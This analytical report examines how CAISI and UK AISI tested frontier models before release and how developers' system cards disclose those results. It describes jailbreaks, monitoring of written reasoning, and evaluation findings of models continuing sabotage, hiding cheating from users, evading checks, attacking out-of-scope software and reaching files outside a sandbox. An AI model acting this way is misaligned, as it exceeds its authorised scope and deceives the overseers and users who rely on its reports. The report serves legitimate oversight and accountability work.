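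The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as OpenAI had planned. Altman had told staff that he hoped for a full release a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI had scheduled two more weeks of attacks by human testers. On 26 June, OpenAI said the government supported its plans for a broad launch unless the additional testing raised concerns. A serious problem would probably have delayed the launch, so the timing suggests that CAISI found none or that OpenAI quickly fixed what CAISI found.

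Nextgov asked OpenAI for more information and got no reply before publication, so it reported that any changes to the models before their release remained unclear. OpenAI's documents offer some clues, because the company published one system card for the preview and another for the general release:

| | Preview card, 26 June | Release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
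| High-risk cyber examples caught by the monitoring system | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| High-risk biology examples caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Success of OpenAI's best automated attack after repairs | 0% | 0% |
| Outside attacks on the safeguards | Mentioned, with no separate section | Separate sections on four private organisations and UK AISI |
| Cyber activity blocked by Sol's safeguards | No comparison with earlier models | About ten times more potentially harmful activity than with earlier models |

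The figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) show that OpenAI had already stopped its best automated attack before the preview began, so that fix can't be a result of CAISI's later testing. The monitoring system's scores barely changed, so by this measure the preview didn't make it noticeably better at catching dangerous requests.

In July, OpenAI first claimed that its safeguards blocked ten times more activity than those of earlier models. It described this as part of a "more conservative approach" and warned that the stricter safeguards could interfere with harmless work. OpenAI may have tightened them during the preview, perhaps after talks with the government. But it did not compare them with the preview's safeguards, which may have been just as strict on 26 June.

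Findings by UK AISI and the private testers led to repairs before the launch, though some of these repairs may have been made before the preview. The extra two weeks gave everyone more time to find and fix flaws, so the request may have improved the safeguards even if CAISI found nothing.

Public evidence shows only that CAISI's own tests took time. The release card's sections on safeguards and outside testing don't mention CAISI, and no official has described a change made because of its results. If the tests found no problems and officials had made the broad launch depend on them, the results helped end the restriction, but the government had imposed that restriction itself.

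### The dispute over the restrictions

The administration defended both interventions on national security grounds. For Anthropic's models, it cited the risk of foreign military use and the jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, it cited the model's abilities and the need for good safeguards. When Mythos 5 partly returned, Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said officials had worked for "just two weeks" to protect both security and American leadership in AI.

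OpenAI complied but objected, writing that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The point about defenders has some merit. The government wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool away from attackers, but defenders can use the same tool to find and repair flaws. A preview for 20 companies gives them a head start and leaves most other defenders with older models.

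David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, criticised the administration. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the global AI race by favouring innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

Sacks's warning is strongest if foreign competitors can offer similar models. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones in cybersecurity. If the evaluations were right, holding back an American model did little to keep those capabilities from hostile governments and gave its customers a reason to try Chinese products. But the delays lasted 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6, which is unlikely to decide a technological race. Uncertainty about regulation may do more harm than the delays. Mark Pincus, an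 investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained that it is hard to build "when there's a moving target".

Legal critics worried more about arbitrary power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said it had no consistent rules or firm limits. Roytburg and Nolan report the concern that, without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. They also point out that the administration had moved far from its position on its first day in office, when it rescinded a Biden-era requirement for developers to submit safety tests, calling it too burdensome.

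Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that the directive met none of these conditions. It added that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, which suggests that this is only a slight exaggeration.

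Officials also disagreed in public about whether the government was approving releases. Lutnick said his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5. A week later, amid reports that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said the June executive order barred mandatory licensing.

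The claim that the government approved nothing was formally correct for OpenAI, which never needed a licence. It was not true of Anthropic in June, when Lutnick's export controls determined who could have its models. Even for OpenAI, the claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of officials approving customers one by one. If the government says it approved nothing, it has no decision to explain, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether CAISI's tests influenced the result.

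## What system cards say about government testing

Unless an institute publishes its own report, most of what the public learns about a government test comes from the developer's system card. Some cards include scores with error margins and describe the fixes made, but others include little more than a thank-you to the institute.

### Five levels of disclosure

A developer's account of a government test can reach one of five levels:

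1. No mention. The developer doesn't name the institute.
2. Institute named. Readers learn that a test took place and perhaps what it covered.
3. Access described. Readers learn which versions of the model the testers had and what help they got.
4. Results with numbers. Readers can see how well the model did and compare it with others.
5. Change or decision stated. The developer explains what it repaired, delayed or decided because of the results.

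A developer can skip a level, for example by announcing a repair without giving scores. The table shows the highest level each card reached for each institute. It covers Anthropic and OpenAI, the only developers with agreements with the American institute before May 2026.

| Card | Institute | Highest level | What the developer wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Both | Institute named | The subjects of a joint test, without results |
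| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | UK AISI | Change stated | Seven universal attacks, all patched |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | UK AISI | Change stated | One jailbreak past every layer, with a patch under way |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unnamed "government organizations" | No mention | Outside results fed into the overall risk assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CAISI | Access described | Two versions supplied, with results in words only |
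| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Change stated | Scores, and "several updates" after a jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | Results with numbers | Times needed for a jailbreak, and no repair by launch |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI | Change stated | Scores, and work to fix the reported jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | CAISI | No mention | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None named in the section on external testing | No mention | General thanks to outside testers |

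OpenAI has disclosed more about UK AISI's work over time. In 2025 it mostly reported the number of jailbreaks, and by July 2026 it was also publishing scores for hacking, sabotage and cheating. Anthropic's disclosure has gone up and down. Its September 2026 system card contained less about UK AISI because Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

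System cards devote much less space to CAISI than to UK AISI, and the GPT-5.6 card does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI tested that model during the preview.

Every card that reached the top level did so because testers had broken the safeguards. A developer can fix a specific jailbreak and report the fix, but it can respond to a high score on a hacking test only by adding safeguards or by changing who gets the model and when. In the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards, OpenAI doesn't link any such choice to a government test result.

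Some statements in system cards sound more informative than they are. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it is "grateful to all of our external testers" and that their input contributes to its "launch decision-making". The second phrase seems to meet the top level of disclosure, but Anthropic doesn't connect it to a particular finding or decision. OpenAI ends its accounts of UK AISI's safeguard tests in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards by saying that it "remains committed to working with UK AISI". The GPT-5.5 card's statement that the model completed a simulated network attack in "1/10 attempts" is more informative, because it can turn out to be wrong and another tester can try to repeat the result.

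### OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.5 tests

Both institutes tested GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's system card gives much more detail about one institute's tests than the other's. OpenAI gave each institute what it calls a "representative launch checkpoint" and a version of the model that refused fewer requests.

CAISI and other parts of the US government tested whether the model could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reports that the testers found no "broad increase" in such abilities over the reduced-refusal version of GPT-5. GPT-5 was more than eight months old by then, so this is more reassuring than a comparison with the previous model would have been. But the lack of a "broad" increase doesn't rule out a large increase in one narrow area.

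In cybersecurity, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and on a test of finding software flaws. Experts who probed the model by hand saw only a marginal increase over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much the model improved on the tests or why the experts were less impressed.

OpenAI published UK AISI's results in numbers, and it gave new figures for GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 card three months later:

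| UK AISI test | GPT-5.4, April card | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks, single attempt | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | – | – |
| Expert-level hacking tasks, at least one success in five attempts | 71.4% ± 19.8 | 90.5% ± 12.9 | – | – |
| Expert-level hacking tasks, number of attempts not stated | – | – | 85.0% ± 11.6 | 95.0% ± 9.8 |
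| 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network | No success | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The error margins are wide because the tests are small. The April figures are consistent with a set of 21 expert-level tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 within five attempts and GPT-5.4 would have solved 15. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these narrow tasks, but its lead was within the margin of error, which the headline score of 90.5% does not show.

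UK AISI said the network result meant that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small company with weak security by itself, once it had access to the network. But the simulation lacked many defences that real companies have, and the model failed a separate simulation of industrial equipment. The scores are a lower bound, because the model kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process in each attempt.

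The figures for GPT-5.5 differ between the two cards, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. UK AISI may have changed its tasks, since the July score for GPT-5.6 Sol fits a set of 20 tasks instead of 21. It may also have rerun GPT-5.5 with a larger budget or tested the released version. GPT-5.5's score rose by about 18 percentage points if the July figure allows one attempt per task, or fell by about 5 if it allows five. So readers can compare models within each card but can't safely combine the cards into one trend.

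The GPT-5.5 card also leaves out when the government tests took place and how long they lasted. It gives more detail about tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks. From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio tested two versions that differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat its tests on the released model. The card doesn't disclose whether the institutes' "representative" version differed in the same way, or whether the institutes planned to repeat their tests.

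OpenAI also doesn't say whether the government results affected the launch. It rated GPT-5.5 below "Critical", its highest cyber risk level, and supported this with its own attempts to get the model to break into well-defended software. UK AISI's and CAISI's results are consistent with that rating, but OpenAI doesn't say that it relied on them. The only changes it reports after a government test are the updates that followed UK AISI's jailbreak.

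There may be good reasons for some of these gaps. Biological test scores could help someone choose a model for making a weapon, and CAISI can do some of its work in classified settings. But the need for secrecy can't explain leaving out test dates, which would be useless to an attacker and would help readers judge whether OpenAI had time to act on the results.

### Sabotage and monitoring tests of GPT-5.6

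The GPT-5.6 card contains some of the most detailed government test results in these cards. UK AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant, for example by deliberately doing a task badly. The testers found no confirmed sabotage when nothing in the situation prompted the model to do it.

They then gave the model partly finished work in which sabotage had already begun. GPT-5.6 Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for GPT-5.4. In 76% of those cases, it considered the sabotage in its private reasoning but didn't tell the user. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials, so the 76% could come from a handful of cases or from hundreds.

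UK AISI warned that the model sometimes showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. These signs appeared in 3.2% of the unprompted trials and 9% of the others. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the low sabotage rates are only initial evidence of good behaviour.

The testers also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples from their hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In one impossible task, it used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at UK AISI.

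Separate tests examined how easily people or other AI systems could catch GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a monitor can read that reasoning. UK AISI found the model easier to monitor than before when the monitor could see the reasoning, but harder when the monitor could see only the model's actions and its messages to the user.

In one test, UK AISI gave models machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to see how they would behave when they had a reason to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol often described its methods in its reasoning as cheating, then played them down or left them out when summarising the work for the user. In some cases it also took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it expected.

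Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and can't disguise it. UK AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had some control over what it wrote in its reasoning, but not enough to defeat the monitors. Without written reasoning, the model could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. UK AISI considered the 3.6-minute result favourable because it was below the trend for the best public models.

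These results make OpenAI look worse in places, so publishing them is better evidence of openness than publishing a favourable verdict would be. A company that uses GPT-5.6 as a coding agent could also act on them, for example by keeping the model's reasoning logs instead of relying on its summaries. But OpenAI doesn't report changing anything because of these tests. It says that reducing unwanted actions by its models is a major research focus, and it bases that statement on its own simulations, which had found a similar problem.

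In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not name the tester that ran a sabotage test similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. It may have been UK AISI, but without a name, readers cannot ask the tester whether Mythos Preview's 7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 1% are comparable.

### Who writes the summaries

OpenAI presents UK AISI's conclusions in the third person, with phrases such as "UK AISI judged that", but doesn't say who drafted these passages or whether the institute approved them. CAISI's results have no named author either.

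Outside testers may have drafted some of the text about their tests in two OpenAI system cards. In the GPT-5.6 card, the passages on UK AISI's tests use British spellings and words, such as "favourable" and "whilst", alongside the American "behavior", which suggests that OpenAI edited a draft from the institute. In the GPT-5.5 card, the passage on SecureBio switches at one point to "we found" when describing SecureBio's finding, so SecureBio probably wrote at least part of it. If UK AISI also supplies drafts, OpenAI is less likely to misstate the institute's results by accident, though it could still cut a sentence or put a bad result far down the page.

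The GPT-5.6 card is clearer about who wrote its account of METR's findings. OpenAI labelled the passage "OpenAI's summary of the report" and linked to METR's full report, so readers can compare the two. The label matters because OpenAI added a charitable interpretation that readers might otherwise have attributed to METR. METR had found an unusually high rate of cheating, and OpenAI commented that this might partly reflect better instruction following and training to be persistent.

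In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic quoted METR's findings at length. METR wrote that it had relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had run only a few tests of its own, over 10 business days. It also mentioned a source it couldn't disclose and said its work wasn't meant to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own policies. A company summarising the same work would be tempted to leave out these limits. Anthropic had quoted UK AISI's interim findings on Fable 5 in the same way.

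Outside testers can also prevent disclosure. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Fable 5.1 card's chapter on alignment with the company's internal messages. The model wrote that the draft was accurate, but that staff had grouped one reported incident with two observations that the draft covered only in general terms. Anthropic printed this review and explained that outside partners had made the two observations and that it needed a third party's approval to describe them. It said neither was as concerning as the reported incident.

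Readers know about the gap only because Anthropic published the review. The partners could be companies, non-profits or government bodies. If government institutes have the same right to withhold approval, a result may be missing from a card because the institute, rather than the developer, chose to withhold it.

### Corrections after publication

Developers sometimes correct their system cards after publishing them. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's assessment of the model's welfare to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Anthropic also corrected its June card for Fable 5, which had described a change in how one capability test was graded but gave scores from runs without that change.

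Other errors are disclosed only in a later card. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had mislabelled some test runs reported in earlier cards as "without thinking" when the models had been using extended reasoning.

OpenAI adds dated notes to its system cards and also publishes separate addenda. Its document list, *Deployment safety*, includes several addenda and updates for the GPT-6 family from autumn 2026. This keeps a record of what changed, but readers have to find and combine several documents to get the full account of one model.

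None of these corrections concerns a government test. The developers may have reported those tests accurately, or errors may be harder to find because outsiders rarely have the institute's own report to compare with the card. OpenAI added results from its own automated attacker to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, almost four weeks after launch, but the passage on UK AISI's safeguard tests still describes the position "as of launch".

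### Simula's comparison of cards

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is a rare outside study of system cards. Simula is a Norwegian research organisation, and CAISS is its Centre for AI Security and Safety, which is separate from CAISI. The study compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged how open and checkable the documents were. It did not test the models.

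They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on private test methods, large amounts of computing power or versions of the model that the public can't use. OpenAI and Google had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

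Simula's sharpest criticism concerns how Anthropic reported a government test. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the system card, but Simula complained that it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline" and called this the clearest case of the card making the model look better than the evidence justified. Simula added that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines in safety.

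The criticism shows a weakness in the five levels, which measure what a developer includes but not how prominently. A card can contain the numbers and still give most readers the wrong impression, especially if it is hundreds of pages long and they read only the summary.

"Seven times more likely" sounds alarming, but Simula's article doesn't give the rates. A rise from 1% to 7% would be much more worrying than a rise from 0.1% to 0.7%. Simula also explains compromising safety research as a model working against tests of its own behaviour, but the UK AISI sabotage tests in the GPT-5.6 card cover safety research more generally, including work unrelated to the model under test.

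### The changed risk rating in the Fable 5.1 card

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk to "low rather than very low" in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Alignment risk here means the chance that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. In April, Anthropic had called this risk very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. On 24 July, the card for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk".

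Anthropic had first raised the rating in a company-wide risk report in August. It said it did so because it was less certain after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, but that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Anthropic also admitted that outside evaluators had caught the incidents and that its own tests had not.

The rating rose because of incidents that Anthropic's tests had missed. Anthropic's own measurements had less effect. In one test of carrying out a hidden task without detection, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, but this didn't change the rating. Anthropic decided that the improvement didn't significantly increase the risk, partly because it now used a stronger model to monitor for such behaviour.

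This is a change in the developer's public account, and a government test may have contributed to it. Mythos 5 was one of the models that took unsanctioned action during UK AISI's exercise in July, and eWeek reports that Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour. But Anthropic doesn't name UK AISI when it explains the rating, and it refers to several incidents. If the exercise contributed, it did so by accident, since the testers had set out to measure hacking ability and the model's unexpected behaviour mattered more.

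Anthropic went ahead with the release despite the higher rating. In the section explaining the rating, it doesn't mention any new safeguard or limit on access that resulted. The company says there that it is less sure of its models than it was in July, but it doesn't say what rating would have made it delay the release.

Anthropic reported another outside finding in more detail. A partner had put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox from which it could send code to a program outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used this connection to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its records, found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, and fixed the flaw. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model hadn't hidden its actions or altered anything outside the test. Anthropic doesn't name the partner. It probably wasn't UK AISI, which had no pre-release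 access, but the description doesn't rule out an American agency.

### What the law requires

In the same card, Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both deal with outside testing, but neither requires a developer to publish a government institute's findings in full.

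SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It must also explain in a general safety framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets companies remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security.

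A developer could probably meet the duty to report on outside evaluators without going beyond the second of the five levels. The law requires the developer to describe the extent of their involvement, which it can do without giving a score or quoting a tester. For the same reason, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to mention CAISI in the GPT-5.6 card, which described the work of several other outside testers.

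The European code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Meta said in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, and xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter.

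That chapter covers the most capable models and provides for more outside testing than SB 53 does. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, along with any available evaluator reports that confidentiality allows them to share. They publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove sensitive details from it.

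European regulators may therefore see outside test reports that never appear in a system card. The public disclosure duties are too weak to explain the differences between cards. OpenAI described UK AISI's attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and the fixes OpenAI made, in July 2025, before either set of rules applied. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card when both sets applied, but the card's general section on external testing names no testers.

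## Government reports published after a model's release

A developer writes its own system card, so a report from the institute that ran the tests gives readers something to check it against. Readers have had to wait for these reports. For the seven models below, the publication lag was between two days and four weeks:

| Model | Release | Institute's report | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
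| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 2 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 days |

UK AISI published all seven reports, the first two jointly with the American institute.

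Two of the release dates need qualifying. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from its system card, in which OpenAI called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. But the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that OpenAI at first limited access to selected organisations. If so, many customers had the model for less than 25 days before UK AISI published its report.

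### Late reports and late tests

A report can come out after a model's release because the institute took time to publish it or because the institute tested the model late. Only tests that finished before the release could have influenced it, even if the public didn't know about them at the time.

The o1 report is the clearest example of a report published after a model's release about testing done before it. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the model's public release. OpenAI must also have had results for GPT-5.5 before launch, because it included them in the system card on launch day.

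UK AISI has since described its first tests of Mythos Preview as pre-deployment testing. It also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The timing of those tests doesn't show when OpenAI received the results.

The report on Opus 4.5 involves both kinds of delay. The AI Security Institute describes the version of Opus 4.5 it tested as a pre-release snapshot. The report also covers Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released 113 and 58 days before the report was published, and the institute doesn't describe those as pre-release versions. Anthropic had said that government partners ran no new pre-deployment evaluations of Opus 4.1, so the institute probably tested that model after its release.

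GPT-6 Astra appeared in a second UK AISI report on 1 December, 89 days after the model's release. For this report, UK AISI used a simulated network called Zero Energy, which it built after April 2026. The abstract gives no test dates, so UK AISI may have run these tests after the September release.

### The reports of 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it announced, without giving any results, that the two institutes had tested the model. The institutes published their results in a report four weeks later. One finding was that American testers had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks.

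The o1 report compared the model with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST gives these results:

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

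The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the other models. It came first in the American hacking test, where it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. In the British test it scored below the best comparison model, so either result alone would have been misleading.

The testers also reported that the version they tested made errors when using software tools and formatting its output, and that they had to adapt their set-up to help it recover. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. Without these caveats, readers could mistake a weak score for evidence that the released model was harmless.

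UK AISI's Opus 4.5 report covered alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The report included three Claude models, so readers could compare the new model with earlier ones.

### Mythos Preview

Six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, UK AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These results match several findings that Anthropic attributes to unnamed outside testers in its system card, so UK AISI was very probably one of those testers.

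The report covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. In cyber range tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

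UK AISI interpreted the results cautiously because it had told the model to attack a network with no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the industrial range, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure there is little evidence of how well it could attack that equipment.

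In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The version tested for the April report had not completed Cooling Tower. UK AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change its estimates considerably, which is a reason to test again after release.

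The May post also showed that UK AISI's individual tasks were becoming too easy. The institute estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. Six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a low limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under that limit and the sixth without it. AISI could tell that both models had far exceeded the earlier trend, but not by how much.

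### The changing figures for GPT-5.5

UK AISI's report on GPT-5.5 came out a week after the model. The software developer Willison (2026) linked to it on 30 April. It gave better scores than OpenAI's system card had, and the scores for Mythos Preview changed too:

| Published | Source | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones |
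|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | UK AISI on Mythos Preview | – | 73% | – | 3 of 10 |
| 23 April | OpenAI's system card | 66.7% | – | 1 of 10 | – |
| 30 April | UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 68.6% | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | UK AISI on the pace of progress | – | – | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10, newer checkpoint |

Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder's account of UK AISI's report explains the difference. UK AISI probably didn't change its tasks or scoring, because GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% in both the card and the report. A larger budget is also an unlikely explanation, because the card gives a limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) for each attempt on the range, and the report's chart runs up to the same number.

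The gap is also smaller than it looks. UK AISI may have made five attempts at each of 21 expert-level tasks, which would fit all these scores. In that case, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 70 of 105 attempts according to the card and 75 according to the report, while Mythos Preview's count fell from 77 to 72.

The most likely explanation is that UK AISI reran or rescored some attempts after OpenAI had finished its card. That would also account for the change in the Mythos Preview figure, which OpenAI's editing can't explain. Alternatively, the two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different versions of the model, since OpenAI gave the institute both a launch checkpoint and a reduced-refusal version.

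The results on The Last Ones may differ by chance alone if UK AISI ran ten new attempts each time. A model with a true success rate of 20% would complete one, two or three of ten attempts about 77% of the time. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 again listed GPT-5.5 at two in ten, so the May figure of three in ten doesn't seem to have replaced the earlier one.

These small changes reversed the ranking of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In the system card, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest success rate of any model on single attempts at expert tasks. A week later its rate was higher than Mythos Preview's, and The Decoder reported that it had "edged out" Anthropic's model. The lead was within the margin of error both times, so it was fair to conclude in each case that the two models were about equal.

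That comparison was the most useful thing the report added. In its passage on UK AISI's tests, OpenAI named only its own earlier models when comparing GPT-5.5 with others. It mentioned that the best result on The Last Ones was three in ten, without saying that Mythos Preview had achieved it. UK AISI named Mythos Preview, so readers learned that a model anyone could buy was about as good at hacking as one that Anthropic had kept from general sale. Willison noticed the same contrast when he linked to the report.

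UK AISI also gave more detail about its tests, which drew on a suite of 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. In one test, The Last Ones, the model starts without any passwords and must get through about 20 computers to reach a protected database. The institute thought that GPT-5.5's hacking ability was a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working without help. If that is right, a developer can't easily avoid creating this ability just by not aiming for it.

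### GPT-6 Astra

Of these reports, the one on GPT-6 Astra differs most from what the developer had emphasised. OpenAI wrote in the system card's opening summary that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

UK AISI asked the models to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and tested whether they would attack software projects that weren't part of it. Constantin reports that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though it was given a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes sent a project harmless contributions first to gain trust, and in some runs it argued against security reviews that had correctly identified its code as malicious.

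Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work, while UK AISI chose situations that might lead a model to attack. UK AISI also switched off the cyber classifiers designed to block such actions. It said the main limitation of its tests was that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. Still, a customer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have expected Astra to exceed its instructions less often than Sol, but in UK AISI's tests it did so more than four times as often.

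The report also contained practical advice. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when UK AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, but it could only get an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. Anyone who runs Astra unattended could therefore define the limits of a task explicitly and avoid automatic replies that sound like consent.

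On 9 September, 19 days before the report, OpenAI added a statement to the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in every setting. UK AISI had tested the model before release, so its findings could have prompted the addition, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

UK AISI's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), found that both models broke into the simulated network Zero Energy in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and UK AISI didn't plant a way in. UK AISI notes that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so customers using the public version would not get the same performance. The result supports OpenAI's decision in September to rate Astra at the company's highest level of cyber risk, but it was published almost three months after that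 decision.

### Reports that don't name the models

UK AISI has also published results without identifying the models. In May 2024 it released test results for five models, which it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that outsiders did not know which models these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, guessed that two recently announced products, GPT-4o and Google's Project Astra, were not among them.

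The institute found that all five models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks and that some gave harmful answers even when nobody was trying to get past their safeguards. It did not say which ones, though a company choosing a chatbot would have wanted to know.

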